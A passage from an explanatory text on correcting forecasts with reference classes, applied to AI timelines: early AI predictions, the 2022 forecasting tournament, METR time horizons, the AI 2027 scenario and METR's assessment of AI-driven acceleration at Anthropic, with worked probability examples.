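A forecaster's claim to have allowed for delay isn't a good enough reason to skip the correction. The Edinburgh planners dropped their allowance for optimism because they had included 15 per cent for risks, which they thought gave them a 90 per cent chance of staying within budget. They had based that 15 per cent on their own experts' judgment, so it was probably optimistic too.

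People also move the date without widening the range. A forecaster who says "2030, give or take a year" may accept the outside view and change the forecast to "2034, give or take a year". The median in the first invented class is 2034, but only about one case in ten falls within a year of it, assuming the cases are spread evenly within each band. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes reference-class forecasting as moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the range towards that of the class.

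Most people badly need the second change. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25 per cent of the time, when it should do so only 2 per cent of the time. Knowing something about the case justifies only a slightly narrower range than that of the class. If the correlation between an expert's predictions and the outcomes is 0.4, the range should be about 92 per cent as wide as that of the class, since √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this hard to believe.

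A missed date makes it more likely that a technology is impossible, but doesn't prove it. Suppose that, in the first invented class, 10 of every 100 projects never succeed. If 2030 passes without a working machine, the machine is not among the 20 that succeed by then, and the chance that it never works rises from 10 per cent to 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent. If 2034 passes as well, the chance rises to 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, and by the end of 2042 it is 10 in 25, or 40 per cent. After waiting sixteen years for a machine that was due in four, a reader should be much more doubtful than at the start, but should still think it more likely than not that someone will eventually make it work.

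## Check which way forecasts of AI have been wrong

A reader who wants to correct a forecast about AI can find precedents for moving the date in either direction. In the 1960s leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation, and they were wrong. In the 2020s panels of experts have repeatedly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that would reconcile the two. He thinks models become more impressive as fast as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. If he is right, the direction of the error depends on the question. Benchmark scores should come sooner than forecast, and wide use and general ability should come later. (A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare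 AI systems.)

### What the early researchers predicted

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many old predictions to test the argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too early because AI has been over-hyped repeatedly. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now often exaggerate how bad it was.

Some of the field's founders really were optimistic, though. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the forecast, which gives a slip ratio of 4. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial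 intelligence would be "substantially solved".

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978 and so cause an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years he had pushed his date back by 16, and 2004, the end of his new range, passed without such a machine.

Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. The context therefore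 qualifies Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do, which was still wrong.

The other is a 1970 article in Life magazine, in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that AI might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so nobody can confirm what he thought in 1970. The Life quotation is therefore too doubtful to count as a failed forecast.

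The famous predictions were also atypical. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The first group was certainly too early and the second probably was, but the largest group may still be right. Muehlhauser adds that most early publications gave no dates, perhaps because skeptics had less reason to write about the subject.

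Some skeptics did publish, and the best of them identified flaws in the methods of the day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did so in a 1965 report, which Muehlhauser expected to be poor but judged largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s. Anyone who took him literally would have wrongly ruled out much that computers could do with other methods.

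After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within the next couple of decades. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual forecasts of it between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues that inflated expectations would end badly. The popular story that the field has promised thinking machines in every decade since the 1950s therefore fits only its first two decades.

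### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala seemed to find a more lasting bias. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

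The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. As a result, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

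Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. Overall, 36 per cent gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 per cent among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. The clustering therefore remains after the correction, but other AI researchers predict dates in this range only half as often as AGI specialists do.

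The research project AI Impacts cleaned the same data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI. With a few additions, this left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six made before 1980 all expected AI in less than the median wait of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is 1 in 64. This supports Muehlhauser's view that the early forecasters were unusually optimistic.

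People who always forecast AI in "about twenty years" aren't necessarily wrong. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year. Then the median wait is 23 years, because 0.97²³ is almost exactly one half. Someone who knew this would have been correct to say "23 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010. Good's mistake was to give a date with a narrow range. Repeating the same estimate is a mistake only if the forecaster should have learned something from the years that passed, which is the case if they didn't know the yearly chance to begin with.

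The collection also overrepresents certain people. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for a few outsiders. The selection effects that make published dates early in other fields may also apply here. AI Impacts suggested that the specialists' dates could be too early by decades because optimists are more likely to enter the field, though the specialists may simply know more. The effect of publication seems smaller. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts it at less than a decade, based on a rough comparison of public statements with surveys.

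### What the 2022 tournament missed

The best evidence of forecasts that dated AI progress too late comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced the estimates of extinction risk. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* to show the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

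| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

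The olympiad result, in July 2025, was the biggest surprise. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same progress in language models produced all four, so the gap between these odds does not show that the experts understood AI far better. In effect, both groups missed one large development, and the superforecasters missed it by more. Both groups made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

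The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

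Individual forecasters did no better than a mechanical rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed the current trend would continue. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe by 2100 was. So the tournament shows that good forecasters expected these AI results too late, but it gives no reason to prefer the long-range views of those who did best.

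### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

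This apparent four years of progress in a few weeks rests on a set of only 15 problems. A score of 14 per cent means about two problems and 33 per cent means five, so the experts were too low by about three problems. A reader of the post pointed out that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The rules also favour a high result, because the question counts the best score on any set, even if later sets prove harder.

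The panel's other forecast was of the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, and a system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by 84 per cent of the increase expected for the year. The forecast was for December, so it could still prove right, but almost any further progress will make it too low.

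The experts allowed a little over eight months for the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is about 1.2 doublings. That pace, one doubling every seven months, is close to the average since 2019 for METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. For the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to about six by December.

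For later years the experts assumed a much slower pace. Their median date for an eight-hour task at 80 per cent success was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so the experts allowed more than three years for each doubling. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the 2030 date depends on a severe one. The measure may also stop being useful. METR warned in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure 50 per cent time horizons above 16 hours, and the Mythos preview was already at about that level.

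In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also claimed that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters at forecasting. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win on this benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), so parity in 2026 would be early. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI has overtaken people, but it doesn't make the superforecasters' date look too early.

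### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters have expected too much of AI, even on benchmarks. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland also accepts that the added detail makes any particular version of the story less likely.

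In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and the group later put it nearer 75 per cent. In the terms used for other technologies, these are slip ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3. At a constant pace, an event the scenario places two years after its start would take 37 months at 65 per cent, or 32 at 75. But progress in the scenario speeds up as AI systems do more of the research, so the first-year shortfall may grow or shrink.

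The average hides large differences. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that the best system scored 80 per cent in August and 82 per cent in late September, a near miss. Revenue at the leading AI companies was ahead of the scenario, according to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders. According to the same reply, one very low grade, for how much AI speeds up research, mostly reflects a revised estimate of how large the effect was to begin with.

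The group's forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction since. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

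People who predicted general AI within a year or so have done much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* scores Elon Musk's forecast that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" as mostly false. A programmer who offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025 was also wrong. Someone else gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. None did, though a single miss at 60 per cent is weak evidence about his judgment.

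Some bold forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at about 6 per cent, using its own definition. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's eight main predictions and rated three as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fall behind and fade, as clearly wrong.

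### Current forecasts of general AI

No one can yet say whether today's forecasts of general AI are too early or too late, but their definitions explain some of the differences between them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, and AI Impacts has since revised its 2047 figure to 2042.

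The researchers also estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so this date should be close to the 2047 date for tasks, but the 50 per cent date for occupations was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question is much larger than any of the yearly revisions. If a writer quotes only one of the two dates, that choice determines how near general AI seems to readers.

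The Institute's panel gave 2050 as its median in spring 2026, using a demanding definition. The system has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat nine out of ten professionals at almost all the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists were also asked when most of them would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it arrives. The date applies only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Since 2050 is the median, the chance by that year is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the overall median to the late 2050s, though combining medians in this way is only approximate.

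The forecasting site Metaculus has much earlier dates. In July 2026 its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The date for the weaker version had moved later, while AI Impacts' had moved earlier, so recent revisions have not all been in the same direction. An AI system could pass the tests for "weakly general AI" in 2028 without coming near the Institute's definition, so both dates could be right despite being 20 years apart.

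### Does the direction depend on the question?

The survey that Epoch AI analysed is the hardest to reconcile with Patel's remark. The AI Digest project asked 421 people around the beginning of 2025 to forecast various results for the end of that year.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
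| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

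Benchmark scores did not consistently rise faster than forecast. Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Public concern was less than a third of the forecast, but this measures opinion rather than use. Revenue, the table's closest measure of wide use, was almost twice the median forecast, contrary to the hypothesis. *AI 2027* also forecast too little revenue, although it forecast too much progress overall.

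The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high partly because the benchmark was flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A system that had never seen the expected answers might not have scored much above 84 per cent, so the forecasts of 88 per cent in the survey and 85 per cent in *AI 2027* may both have been out of reach.

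The direction of the error on benchmarks also depends at least partly on the forecaster's outlook. AI Digest recruited people for its survey mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of those who replied expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. These enthusiasts were close on most benchmarks, whereas the more cautious participants in the 2022 tournament were too low. *AI 2027* made still bolder forecasts, which were too high on average. Within the survey, however, people who gave dates after 2030 did about as well as those who gave earlier ones.

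Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure, which was months out of date. Epoch AI put the correct figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. Like solar panel makers, these companies already had products on sale and needed no further invention to find more customers.

However, revenue doesn't measure how much useful work a technology can do, because firms can find it worth buying for some tasks long before it can replace their staff. The AI industry also grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and nearly every large American company had its own AI group. One expert system at the Digital Equipment Corporation reportedly saved $40 million a year. But Fortune magazine warned in 1984 that systems that routinely beat human experts would be much rarer than the publicity suggested, and it was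 right.

Driverless cars fit the hypothesis much better, since every date on Brooks's list that had passed by 2026 was too early. One reason may be that a car has to succeed almost every time, while a system taking a benchmark earns credit for each problem it solves. Suppose a system completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 186 minutes, as in METR's figures, and is equally likely to fail in any minute of work. It would then complete 99 per cent of tasks only if they took about eight minutes (186 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.8), and 99.9 per cent only if they took less than one. Real failures aren't spread so evenly, but a system can score impressively long before anyone would trust it unsupervised. The evidence better fits a narrower hypothesis, that forecasters are most likely to be too early about uses in which mistakes are serious and nobody is there to correct them.

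The timing of results also distorts the comparison. A forecast that a score will reach 14 per cent by December can prove too low in January, but it can't prove too high until December is over. Both of the panel's forecasts for 2026 were reported on before their deadlines, so they could only make the experts look too cautious. A fair test has to wait until all the questions are due, including those where little happened.

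The record of general AI forecasts is distorted in the opposite direction. Until general AI arrives, we can score only the forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. A forecast of 2050 might be 20 years too late, but nobody can find that out before general AI exists. We would therefore see the unbroken run of early dates from Simon to Musk whether most forecasters expect general AI too soon or only those who name the nearest dates do.

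## Judge a forecast of transformative AI step by step

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, gave an even chance that a leading AI company would have an "automated coder" by the middle of 2028. On 10 November his group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Many readers will find both forecasts too strange and too early. The April forecast is easier to work through, and the November one shows what to do when a forecast changes.

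### What would have to happen

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, defines an automated coder as AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. The AI can be worse than people at some programming tasks, as long as the company would do better with only the AI than with only the people. No company faces this choice, so nobody will see the moment when AI reaches the milestone, and people could argue for months about whether it has.

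The superhuman AI researcher in the November forecast is harder to build than an automated coder. A company has a superhuman researcher if it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could almost certainly write software too, so by any given date, an automated coder should be at least as likely as the researcher.

Both dates also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had not thought much about this assumption until then. If governments or companies deliberately slow down and the date passes, the forecast has not failed. A reader who wants to know what will happen also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

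Neither milestone alone would transform the world. A company could automate all its programming while hospitals and building sites carried on as before. For transformation to follow, at least two further claims must hold: that automated research makes AI much more capable, and that people then use it to change the rest of the economy. Eth and Davidson (2025) support the first claim in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Skeptics reply that AI can learn most kinds of work only through slow and expensive use in the real world, and that no AI, however intelligent, can know in advance what a drug does over decades. A reader who gives the milestone an even chance, and gives each further claim an even chance if the earlier ones hold, should put transformation at one in eight.

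### Why it sounds absurd, and what might rule it out

An automated coder would break no known law of nature. It can still seem absurd because it is unfamiliar and resembles fiction (*AI 2027* was written as a story). But the idea traces back to people who took measurements, so its resemblance to fiction shouldn't count for much.

Distrust of the speakers is a better reason for caution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. AI Futures Project counts such statements as weak evidence. It reasons that if nobody at the AI companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one, so some of them expecting it must make it slightly more likely. This is correct, but companies that need investors might say much the same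 whatever their staff believed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. AI Futures Project has nothing to sell, but it wants companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and early dates help its case, which is a reason to check its published calculations.

Critics have also argued that present methods will fail. One argues that language models can't notice which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, as a researcher must. This objection applies only to language models, so it doesn't show that the goal is impossible. But the leading companies all rely on them, so if the critic is right, the date could be much later. The forecasters also see things that might slow progress in AI coding. Lifland suspects a shortage of training data, and Halstead suspects that the models' judgment and trustworthiness will improve more slowly than their technical skill. All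 of these are reasons to move the forecast date later.

### A starting probability

Under Davidson's rule for long research efforts, a first-year probability of 1/300 and 70 years of failure give a starting probability of 1/370 for general AI in the next year. Raising that to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 369. A single graph can't provide evidence that strong, and anyone who was convinced by one should be worried.

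But the rule deliberately leaves out what AI systems can already do, and it concerns AI that can do virtually all mental work, not just programming. People with working systems who name a date two years away already have much of the evidence the rule leaves out. For a date claim like Kokotajlo's, the better starting point is therefore how often such people meet the dates they name. That rate replaces the 1/370, since multiplying the two would count the project's difficulty twice.

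### Where mid-2028 came from

Kokotajlo's April date relied mostly on METR's time horizon. In August the group added a method it prefers, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speed-up is 2, and the gain over working without AI is 1. The method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate until it reaches 19, when programming goes 20 times as fast as it would without AI. The group takes that speed-up as the mark of an automated coder.

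Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes if his estimate of the present speed-up is wrong.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | spring 2030 |
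| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |

All four rows use numbers from the group's discussion. The 1.04 comes from a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, and the same surveys suggest the faster doubling time. So even people who agree about the future can get dates more than two and a half years apart if they disagree about how much AI helps programmers today.

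The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company and METR's time horizon, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring. I think their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and all three would be wrong if AI progress slowed. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have favoured inputs that fitted their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

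Before correcting a date, a reader should check whether the forecaster has already corrected it. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He did the same when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, choosing 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Halstead cut the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier, so his forecast includes no allowance for delay, and a reader can add one without counting it twice.

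To illustrate, we can use the first invented reference class from the chapter on dates, in which 20 per cent of projects succeed by the forecast date and 50 per cent within twice the time. The middle of 2028 is 26 months after April 2026, so these rates give a 20 per cent chance of an automated coder by then and a 50 per cent chance by August 2030. Lifland's own April median was close to this, at mid-2030.

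The likely direction of error is less clear than for most technologies. In January 2025 Kokotajlo expected general AI in 2027. By that August he had moved his date to the end of 2029, and he has since moved it earlier. Someone who always says "soon" would not have moved the date later. The group has also raised its grading of progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. But an automated coder has to work with no human engineers to catch its mistakes, and forecasts of systems like that have most often been too early. The class already allows for delay, so none of this justifies a further correction.

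### Combining the figures

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, accept everything so far. Ana gives 70 per cent of the weight to Kokotajlo's 50 per cent and the rest to the class, because he extends a measured trend over a short period. Ben does the reverse, because most of the inputs are guesses:

Ana: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 per cent

Ben: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 per cent

Both are reasonable. They agree on every fact and differ only in how much they trust a model of something that has never happened.

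Ana may still feel that 41 per cent is far too high for something so strange. If she then applies the likelihood ratio of two thirds for absurdity, her odds fall from 0.69 to 0.46 and her probability to about 32 per cent. That is close to Ben's estimate, but she has none of his reasons for it. She has also counted the same doubt twice, because she had already given weight to a class full of novel technologies that arrived late or never.

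### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision followed an unusual study in which METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October, with access to internal data and researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

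The central figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

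Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). If the same 80 per cent applies to the extra 0.4 in the 1.4 figure, the speed-up from AI is only 1.3. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. So the finding is either well above what one informed forecaster expected or roughly in line with it, depending on which comparison we use.

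For overall progress to speed up 1.7 times, researchers' work has to speed up by much more, because progress also depends on computation, and faster researchers don't create more computers. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought. Such surveys are poor evidence whichever conclusion they support. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to a similar survey that Anthropic used to argue that the risk was low, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

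Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to verify. METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, but they let it use their models for free.

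The company's own public figures had been lower. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in it. The public statement was true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to 2 the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

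Anthropic has also shared a graph of the proportion of its research tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues used this graph in their new forecast. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR's view of the next year is the least certain part of its assessment. It saw no major obstacle to further progress, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has no confidence in that conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

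### Redoing the numbers

Lifland and colleagues used this to estimate a date for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if it has to match the speed-up of 1.7, and a later date if it also has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

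The February date deserves little weight. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest of the three, put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4 per cent. The group has some ideas about why the model failed but no firm conclusion, and discarding the runs that don't match the latest measurement doesn't make the model reliable.

The forecasters say a superhuman researcher is "likely" in 2027, without giving a shared figure. Suppose "likely" means 60 per cent if nobody slows down, and suppose there is a one in four chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out 2027. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, but President Trump disagreed.) The forecast probability then falls to 45 per cent. The class needs no such adjustment, because it already includes projects that somebody stopped.

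| Forecast | Forecasters | Reference class | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: automated coder by mid-2028 | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 41 per cent | 29 per cent |
| November: superhuman researcher by end of 2027 | 45 per cent | 20 per cent | 38 per cent | 28 per cent |

The second row gives similar figures to the first, but for a harder milestone half a year sooner, so both judges have changed their views a lot. METR's findings are the main reason the forecasters changed their minds, so neither judge should raise the figure again because of those findings.

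### What the same tools do in ordinary work

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and most research isn't well specified. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked instead at figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He took the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI 80 per cent of the time, and compared it with two predictions, one from *AI 2027* and one made by extending METR's measurements. Between June and October, the length grew far more slowly than either prediction, and the gap was widening. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because they favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

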